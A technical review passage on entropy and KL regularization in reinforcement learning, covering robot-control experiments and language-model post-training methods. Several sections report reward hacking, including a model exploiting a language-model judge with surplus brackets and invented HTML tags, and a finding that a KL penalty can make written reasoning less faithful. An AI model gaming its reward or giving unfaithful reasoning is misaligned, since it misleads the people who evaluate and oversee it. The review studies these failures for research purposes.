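Experimenters can use simulated robots and vehicles to see how regularization works in neural networks, which only approximate the optimal policies in the proofs. They write the true reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their traffic and diabetes simulators, so they can measure exactly how well an agent does. They can also introduce one error at a time, such as a heavier limb or a noisy sensor, and repeat the training many times.

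In these experiments, researchers usually train an agent, freeze its policy, then change its environment and measure how much reward the policy still earns. Most of the experiments therefore don't test continuity, since the continuity proofs are about how far value errors move the policy.

### Changing the world after training

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, with TD3, a similar algorithm without one. Agents learned to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm and were then tested with an obstacle in the way. The TD3 agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC agent had learned many routes, and some of them still worked.

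In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and neither did at larger shifts.

When the experimenters displaced the puck 20 steps into an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with large displacements. Maximum-entropy agents with a large bonus also did about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness when the masses of objects differed from those in training.

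Adding noise to a deterministic policy doesn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past penalized areas and varied its route only where there was room. A TD3 agent with added noise could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalized areas.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested changed rewards on four standard movement tasks. They replaced the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − log π(a|s), the worst case according to their theorem, and only the maximum-entropy agents scored well. But on average the new score is the ordinary reward plus an entropy bonus with α = 1, which is the kind of score these agents learn to maximize. The result therefore mostly confirms the algebra, and it provides little evidence about ordinary mistakes in a reward, such as an omitted side effect.

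### Keeping away from the edge

A more recent experiment helps explain some of this robustness. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained 25 SAC agents at each of ten temperatures, without disturbances. In the tests, each agent chose its policy's most probable action at every step, and the experimenters added random noise to that action.

In one task, the agent balances a pendulum and earns more reward the closer the pendulum leans to 40 degrees from upright, an angle its motor is too weak to hold. The agent fails if the pendulum tips past 90 degrees. In the other task, a one-legged robot hops forward and fails if it loses its upright posture. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure. The strongest possible action is 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper.

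| Temperature α | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Near the edge of failure, only a few actions are safe, so an agent can't act very randomly and survive there. A maximum-entropy agent's objective also includes future entropy, which gives it a reason to stay where many actions are safe. At higher temperatures, the pendulum agents leaned less and therefore earned less reward. The hoppers moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some learned to stand still.

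Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, which is that failing ended the episode and the agent could then collect no more entropy reward. Massiani and colleagues note that this acts as an extra penalty for failure, which grows with the temperature. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this penalty from the value of having more safe options.

Continuity in the values also can't explain the agents' robustness. A softmax policy's most probable action is the greedy one, so these agents tolerated a lot of noise while following a rule with no continuity guarantee.

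### Noise in what the agent sees

Sensor noise changes the agent's actions because the agent receives different observations of the same situation. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) studied this in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, to train 50 agents with five levels of entropy bonus, including zero. The agents learned to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

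They then added noise to the agents' observations. On the Lorenz system, agents trained with larger bonuses tended to lose less performance. On the other system, this held only up to an intermediate bonus, and the agents with the largest bonus were more sensitive to the noise again. The experimenters also calculated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant from the size of its weights, and this bound followed the same pattern.

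That constant limits how fast the agent's average action changes with its observations, not with its value estimates. The experimenters also phased out the bonus during the first quarter of training, so by the end the agents were maximizing ordinary reward. The proofs about optimal regularized policies therefore don't apply to these agents, and the early randomness must have led training to smoother solutions.

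Other methods can make an agent robust without relying on entropy. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalized steep slopes in the learned value function, so that similar states had similar values, and trained the agent to prepare for the worst state near the one it expected. They tested the agent on a simulated four-legged robot with 121 combinations of mass and friction. It received more reward than ordinary PPO when the robot's mass was normal or lower and its friction was normal or higher.

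### How entropy can mislead an agent

An entropy bonus can also draw an agent away from the right solution. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two consecutive actions, each a number between −1 and 1. If the first action is negative, the agent reaches a good state, where an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. If the first action is zero or positive, the agent reaches a bad state, where every action loses 1.

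The best policy goes to the good state and earns 1. But at α = 1, the soft value of the good state is only about log(0.2·e) = −0.61, because the worthwhile actions span a range of width 0.2. In the bad state all actions are equally bad, so the agent loses no reward by acting at random. The soft value there is higher, at log(2/e) = −0.31, so the maximum-entropy agent prefers the bad state.

The exact regularized policy would still choose the good state about 43% of the time, but SAC went to the bad state almost every time. SAC's policy is a bell curve, which has to be much narrower than the range of good actions to stay inside it. This lowers the policy's entropy in the good state, so SAC values that state even less.

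A lower temperature fixes this example. At α = 0.1 the soft values are 0.84 for the good state and −0.93 for the bad one, and the ranking is correct for any α below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues show that the same problem can arise at any positive temperature with different rewards. They also prove that in any problem with continuous actions, adding certain states can leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as possible. The earlier limit on lost reward still holds, but it rises as the range of good actions narrows, and the added states can make that range extremely narrow.

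Experiments on realistic simulated tasks compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus, using five training runs per task. PPO did better on three tasks that need precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a drone along a straight path and walking with a four-legged robot. SAC could fly the drone in a simplified version where it controlled only total thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to set the speed of all four rotors.

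SAC did better than PPO at balancing a two-part arm, hopping, and getting around a wall. In the wall task, PPO moved straight toward the goal, stopped exploring too early, and got stuck in front of the wall. The entropy bonus kept SAC trying other directions until it found a way around.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by training a second value network on SAC's own data without the entropy bonuses. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this network gave the highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, much as PPO did. SAC's usual value network favored actions that took the vehicle further off the path, where SAC's policy would have high entropy.

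They then changed SAC so that it used the second network's values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. The table shows average total reward, where higher is better:

| Method | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatically adjusted α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC, switching between networks | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The gains on the first two tasks support the explanation, although results varied a lot between runs. On the vehicle task, the standard deviations for the first and last methods were 868 and 725, about as large as the improvement. Switching between networks also weakens the case for continuity, because a small value error can change which network the agent uses in a given state, which can abruptly change the policy there.

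Entropy regularization kept the pendulum away from failure but drew the vehicle toward it, probably because failure ended the pendulum's episode, while the vehicle could leave its path and keep collecting entropy bonuses. Massiani and colleagues saw the same effect in a small grid world where an agent could fall off a cliff and still receive these bonuses. Whatever the fixed penalty for falling, a high enough temperature made the bonuses outweigh it.

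### Overconfident reference policies

Randomness is especially risky when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior. In a review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) warns that a very random policy may then choose actions missing from the records, where the learned values are unreliable. Designers can instead train a reference policy on expert demonstrations and penalize KL divergence from it. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that this method can also fail badly.

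For robots, the reference policy is usually a neural network that outputs a mean action and a variance for each state. Designers train it to make the expert's actions as likely as possible, which determines its output only in states like those the expert visited. Rudner and colleagues found that in other states the variance kept shrinking toward zero as training continued, so it was lowest in the states least like those in the expert's data.

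This matters because the KL divergence between two bell curves depends heavily on the reference's variance. If the agent's policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

If σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.3, the divergence is 4.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 497 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient for updating the policy contains the term α(a − μ₀)/σ₀², so it also grows without limit as σ₀² shrinks.

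When the reference policy has a very small variance, even the exact optimum stays close to it. If the value of action a rises linearly with slope g, multiplying the reference's bell curve by exp(ga/α) moves its mean by gσ₀²/α, where σ₀² is the reference's variance, and leaves its width unchanged. With g = 1 and α = 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1 if the variance is 0.01, but by only 0.00001 if the variance is one in a million. With the smaller variance, the policy barely responds to values, whether they are correct or not, so it copies the network's guesses in states that no expert visited.

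To separate the effect of the variance from that of the mean action's quality, Rudner and colleagues used reference policies whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and fixed the variance at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. In simulated movement tasks, smaller variances led to much larger KL penalties and gradients, and the agents' performance improved less or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to handle.

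Another experiment, in which a simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door, used a better mean action. Every reference had the same mean action, which on its own opened the door about 80% of the time. When neural networks supplied the variance, the trained agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse.

These networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so preventing the variance from reaching zero isn't enough. The reference policy needs low variance where the expert has shown what to do and higher variance elsewhere. Combining several networks, a common way to estimate uncertainty, didn't achieve this.

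To fix this, Rudner and colleagues propose using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that bases its predictions on how similar the current state is to the demonstrated ones. Its variance is low near the demonstrations and rises to a high default value far from them. In the simplest case, with one exact demonstration and a default variance of 1, the variance is 1 minus the square of the similarity, so it is about 0.02 when the similarity is 0.99 and 1 when the similarity is zero.

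With this variance and the same mean action, agents opened the door nearly 100% of the time. They reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice, while AWAC, the best earlier method, took four times as many. In a running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15. But the method takes more computing time. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

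The agent with a Gaussian process reference learns better partly because it can explore freely in unfamiliar states. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital would want an agent to be cautious in those states, like the pessimistic imitator from the previous section, which asks a doctor.

### How far does the policy move?

None of these experiments measures how much a policy changes for a value error of a given size. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues came closest by recording the KL divergence between successive policies during training. On the Lorenz system, larger entropy bonuses seemed to reduce this divergence slightly. On the other system, it was highest with no bonus and with the largest one. But they didn't compare these policy changes with the changes in the value estimates. A direct test would add errors of known size to the values, retrain the policy and compare the resulting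 policy change with the bound, ε/(2α).

The results could differ from the theory because the proofs assume that the agent can represent the exact softmax policy, while SAC usually approximates it with a single bell curve. Suppose an agent can pass a wall on the left or the right about equally well. The softmax policy then has two separate peaks. SAC looks for the bell curve with the smallest KL divergence from the softmax policy. A curve that matches a peak containing a share w of the probability has a divergence of log(1/w), so matching the larger peak gives the smaller divergence.

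Suppose a small value error changes the shares from 51% left and 49% right to 49% left and 51% right. The softmax policy moves two percentage points of probability, but the best bell curve moves from one side of the wall to the other. An agent that had already learned to go left might keep doing so, but two agents trained from scratch on almost identical values could end up on opposite sides, even though both used entropy regularization.

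## Experiments and published practice with language models

Language models give a separate probability to every possible next token, so their policies aren't limited to a single bell curve. A large enough model could therefore represent the regularized policy almost exactly, and its answer probabilities would then change gradually as value errors grow. Whether a trained model behaves this way depends on how developers apply the KL penalty and how strong they make it.

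### How the penalty enters training

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The algorithm estimates the KL divergence by summing log(π/ref) over the tokens in an answer. This sum is the log-ratio for the whole answer, so the per-token penalties add up to the per-answer penalty. If the model has made each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the reference did, the log-ratio is 100·log 1.05, or 4.9. At α = 0.05, the penalty is 0.24.

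*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on where the algorithm puts the log-ratio used to estimate it. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the answer's reward, the average update is exactly right. Some programs instead put the log-ratio into the loss, the quantity they differentiate to update the network. The average update from the penalty is then zero, because probabilities always sum to one and so the changes in their logarithms, weighted by probability, cancel out. The penalty only adds noise, and several of the paper's training runs with this setup became unstable.

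GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, uses a different estimate in the loss, x − 1 − log x, where x is ref/π for a token. This estimate varies less from sample to sample, but differentiating it penalizes the reversed divergence, KL(ref‖π), at each token. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with both versions at α = 0.05. The correct version scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Both versions trained stably and scored higher with smaller values of α.

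The reversed penalty also changes the continuity guarantee. For a single choice, its best policy is

opt(a) = α·ref(a)/(Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a constant, higher than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this formula and note that GRPO may have ended up with the reversed penalty by accident. Suppose two tokens each have a reference probability of one in a million and earn a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0. At α = 0.1, each of the two gets 45% of the probability. If the reward of one falls by 0.00001, its share drops to 1% and the other's rises to 89%. Under the ordinary KL penalty, an error of that size could move at most 0.005 percentage points.

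The way GRPO normalizes rewards also undermines continuity. It subtracts the average reward of a prompt's answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Two answers with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 therefore become −1 and +1, as they would if their rewards were 0 and 1. If errors of 0.001 reverse their order, the two training signals swap. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the temperature α by it, so the temperature falls toward zero when answers are nearly tied. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes the change very steep rather than a true jump. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division.

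### Overoptimization and early stopping

Much of the later work on KL penalties builds on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by Best-of-N sampling.

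The gold reward first rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit well:

Best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For Best-of-N, the gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the Best-of-N formula from data up to 6 nats, then confirmed that it still held at up to about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*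 (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Larger proxy reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold rewards. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Well-behaved errors that are independent of quality can't explain why the gold reward fell after its peak. Gao and colleagues think it fell mostly because the proxies scored answers inaccurately when they differed from the training data.

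However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same improvement. Wording changes that affect neither reward still increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, much as stopping early would have done, but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy. The penalized models had higher proxy rewards at the same distance, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. They also used PPO, whose limit on each update already slows the policy's departure from the initial model.

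An idealized calculation shows why stopping early and penalizing KL divergence can be equivalent. A natural policy gradient step of size η multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·reward) and rescales. After k steps without any penalty, the policy is

ref(a)·exp(ηk·r(a))/Z

This is the regularized policy with α = 1/(ηk). Stopping when ηk reaches 10 therefore gives the same policy as training to the end with α = 0.1, and the same bound on how far value errors can move it. So a model trained without a KL penalty isn't necessarily greedy, but its effective temperature keeps falling as training continues, whereas a fixed penalty sets a lower limit on it. With either method, a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know where it peaks.

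### Letting the reference move

The reference is usually a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, but some developers update it during training. In a *reference reset*, they periodically replace the reference with the current model and continue training with the same α.

Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/α). If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is ref(a)·exp(i·r(a)/α)/Z, so resetting the reference each round has the same effect as dividing the temperature by i. With a constant reward error of 0.01 and α = 0.1, the continuity bound grows from 5 percentage points after one round to 50 after ten. Each round changes the policy gradually, but the effect of the error accumulates because it shifts the policy in the same direction every time.

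Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this equivalence and tested whether trained models follow it. Their models learned to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to a human-written one:

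| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, no value of α with a fixed reference worked as well as resetting the reference. Resets must therefore do more than lower the temperature, since a smaller α would also do that. The model that training produces depends on the path training takes, and the formula for the optimum doesn't fully describe it.

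The reference can also move continuously. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that puts weight w on divergence from the initial model and 1 − w on divergence from the current one. This is equivalent to a single KL penalty toward a blend in which each answer's probability is proportional to initial^w · current^(1−w). He, Qu and colleagues argue that PPO is too restrictive because it makes the model stay close to both policies separately, and that the blend gives the model more room to improve.

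The blend also determines where training ends. Write A for an answer's reward minus the average reward. Each ideal update gives

new = initial^w · current^(1−w) · exp(A/α) / Z

When the policy stops changing, the new and current policies are the same, and solving for the policy gives initial·exp(A/(wα))/Z, an ordinary regularized policy with temperature wα. One set of experiments used w = 0.1 and α = 0.05, with rewards measured in standard deviations, so the final temperature would be 0.005. If w is zero, nothing holds the model near its starting point and the temperature falls toward zero. Experiments with w = 0 showed reward hacking. The model's answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% never reached a proper end.

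The DAR algorithm trains a model to imitate sampled answers, raising their probability, and gives better answers more weight. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's, averaged over tests of summarizing, helpfulness and harmlessness. The RLOO algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

| Method | Qwen2-7B, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B, judged by GPT-5.1 |
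|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% |
| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% |

Only part of this advantage comes from the moving reference. Adding the two-part penalty to PPO raised its win rate on the helpfulness task from 80.9% to 88.4%. But using the penalty with a standard policy gradient instead of weighted imitation made training unstable, and the reward collapsed. DAR's advantage also varied by task. With Qwen2-7B, its win rate exceeded GRPO's by 15 points on summaries but by only 0.3 points on harmlessness.

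### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because long training in each round leads the model to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change the average reward. They argue that true quality rarely differs much between very similar answers, so a sharp peak, where a tiny change would lose a lot of reward, is probably an error in the reward.

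*Gradient regularization* avoids such peaks directly by penalizing the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, recomputes it, and uses the difference to move the parameters toward flatter regions. On eight processors, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

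The next table compares the method to a KL penalty and to no regularization, using Qwen2.5 models. In the first three rows, the reward comes from a model trained to predict GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, and the score is how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Qwen model's answers to reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with either an exact checker or a small language model as the judge.

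| Reward | Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned preferences | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned preferences | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Exact checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact checker | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
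| Language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped whenever the reward came from a model that the policy could exploit, and it hurt or made little difference when the checker was exact. In the most extreme case, shown in the last row, the model trained without regularization learned to exploit the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

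A milder problem occurred even with an exact checker. The checker also rewarded correct formatting, and unregularized training of the smallest model favored format at the expense of accuracy. On harder competition problems, unregularized training first improved accuracy at every difficulty level, but after 250 steps, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

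Gradient regularization scored best in every row, though its lead over KL was small for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with learned preferences. The experimenters repeated that case with other reward models, and with the most accurate one, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization. The theoretical justification for gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, neither of which applies to text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor a reward error that covers a broad, flat region.

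The method limits how much the reward changes when the model's parameters change. It doesn't replace the continuity guarantee, which limits how much the policy changes when the reward does. In a perfectly flat region, many different policies earn the same reward, so a slight change in the reward could favor any of them.

### Mode collapse

After reinforcement learning, language models often give less varied answers. In the final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself favors this, even with perfect training. They start from the odds formula, in which a reward gap between two answers multiplies the reference's odds by exp(gap/α). If the rewards are equal, the odds do not change, whatever α is. If α is small, even a slight gap can change them enormously. With a reward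 gap of 0.1 and α = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the odds change by a factor of about 10⁴³.

Suppose a problem has two good solutions, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The table shows how often the regularized model gives B:

| Reward of B minus reward of A | α = 0.1 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.002 | 10.2% | 45% |
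| 0.005 | 10.5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 99.96% |

At α = 0.001, raising B's reward by 0.5% of the full range takes B from a rare answer to nearly the only one. Few learned reward models are that accurate, so their errors would determine which solution the language model gives. The policy does vary smoothly with reward, but almost all of the change happens within a band of reward differences a few thousandths wide.

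Under pass/fail grading, two correct solutions get the same reward, so the model should keep giving solution B 10% of the time. Large errors become the main concern, because a checker that wrongly rejects B makes an error of 1, and an α near 0.001 is too small to soften its effect on the policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), evens out the good answers. For every answer whose reward is above a threshold, it replaces the reward with

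r(z) + α·log(ref(z)/ref(a))

where z is the most common good answer under the reference. This cancels the reference's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. In the example, with equal rewards and α = 0.001, a bonus of only 0.0022 for B is enough.

However, the threshold can bring back a jump. Suppose A has reward 1, the threshold is 0.9 and α = 0.1. The regularized model gives B 4% of the time if B's reward is just below 0.9, and 50% of the time if it is just above. This doesn't matter for pass/fail rewards, but with a learned reward model, a tiny error near the threshold could have a large effect.

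In one test of the theory, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer "1" or "2", with the same reward for either. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

The formula explains only part of this collapse. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's odds instead of removing one answer, and a run that ends on the less likely number contradicts the formula. Random differences during training must have grown until one answer dominated. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, a tendency that a carefully tuned KL penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability,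 so that common answers gain less. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep a penalty toward the initial model but change the divergence, and report more varied solutions and less forgetting on mathematics and database tasks.

MARA also helped on a task without exact answers. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on users' chat messages, and a second reward model, not used in training, scored the results. GRPO scored 1.32, MARA 1.45, and MARA with the reversed KL penalty 1.60. MARA's answers had more varied wording, but a comparison of text embeddings showed that they were less varied in meaning than the base model's.

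### What developers disclose

Published training recipes differ on whether to include a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues briefly for dropping it. When a model learns to reason at length, its distribution moves far from the initial model, so the report concludes that restricting that movement isn't necessary. The researchers also used an exact check of the final answer as the reward, to avoid the errors of a learned reward model.

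This explains why the penalty would hinder training, but it doesn't establish that removing it is harmless. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The report breaks this gain down by technique but doesn't measure the effect of removing the KL term separately. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty.

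DAPO still limits each update. Once a token's probability rises to 1.28 times its value at the start of a batch, or falls to 0.8 times, the algorithm stops rewarding further change in that direction. The developers raised the upper limit from 1.2 because the model's entropy was collapsing. At 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in one batch, while one at 90% was effectively unrestricted. The higher limit kept the answers more varied. These limits slow the policy's change but don't tie it to a reference policy, since a factor of 1.28 per batch compounds to about 230,000 over 50 batches.

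According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind two open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, also left out the KL penalty for tasks with exact checkers, so that the model could move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. Shah and colleagues' experiments support that reason when a model trains on answers written by a slightly older version of itself, which developers often do to save time. With answers several updates old, training became unstable without a penalty but stayed steady with a penalty of α = 0.005.

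Resetting the reference policy also has a practical purpose. Liu and colleagues proposed resets for language models in 2025 to stop the growing KL term from outweighing the reward, and they reset the reference when the reward stopped improving. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

Large-scale training still uses the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (April 2026) describes it as heavily used in large post-training recipes. In June 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that DeepSeek and Kimi use a KL penalty or something close to it, and that the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 was trained with entropy regularization. The institute also found that a KL penalty on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less faithful account of what the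 model does.

The institute notes that it isn't public whether the developers of the leading closed models use a KL penalty. Earlier published work on training from human and AI feedback included one, but current practice may differ. Without knowing the penalty's weight, the scale of the rewards and the number of resets, nobody outside these companies can calculate a continuity bound for their models.

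### Final scores and continuity

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) has the result closest to a continuity claim for language models. It analyzes a mathematical model of training in which the checker makes mistakes. Let J be the probability that the checker passes a correct answer minus the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Without a KL penalty, training drives the share of correct answers to 100% if J is positive and to zero if J is negative, so a tiny change in the checker that moves J across zero reverses the outcome. With any positive penalty, the share settles at an intermediate value that changes smoothly with J.

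How much this helps again depends on α. Correct answers earn J more than incorrect ones on average, so under the ordinary KL penalty J plays the same role as the value gap between the two antibiotics. If the reference policy is right half the time and J falls from 0.01 to −0.01, accuracy drops by 5 percentage points at α = 0.1 and by almost 100 at α = 0.001, just as the share of drug A did.

The experiments mostly compare the final scores of different training methods, not the policies that result from slightly different rewards. The reward perturbation experiments described earlier came closer to comparing such policies, but they didn't vary the strength of the penalty.

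Variation between repeated runs gives a rough idea of how sensitive training is, though it comes from randomness and not from changes in the reward. It doesn't show a consistent benefit from KL regularization. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments with the smallest model, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.3 points without a penalty and 1.2 with one when the checker was exact. With the language model judge, it was 3.8 without a penalty and 1.7 with one. Three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference. In He and colleagues' summarization test with Qwen2.5-7B, the reported variation in win rate was 5.8 points for PPO and 0.6 for DAR. Both methods penalize divergence from the initial model, so the training algorithm can evidently matter as much as the penalty.

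Very different policies can earn similar scores. In the task with two equally correct numbers, most runs earned close to the maximum reward, whether the model always answered "1", always answered "2" or used both.
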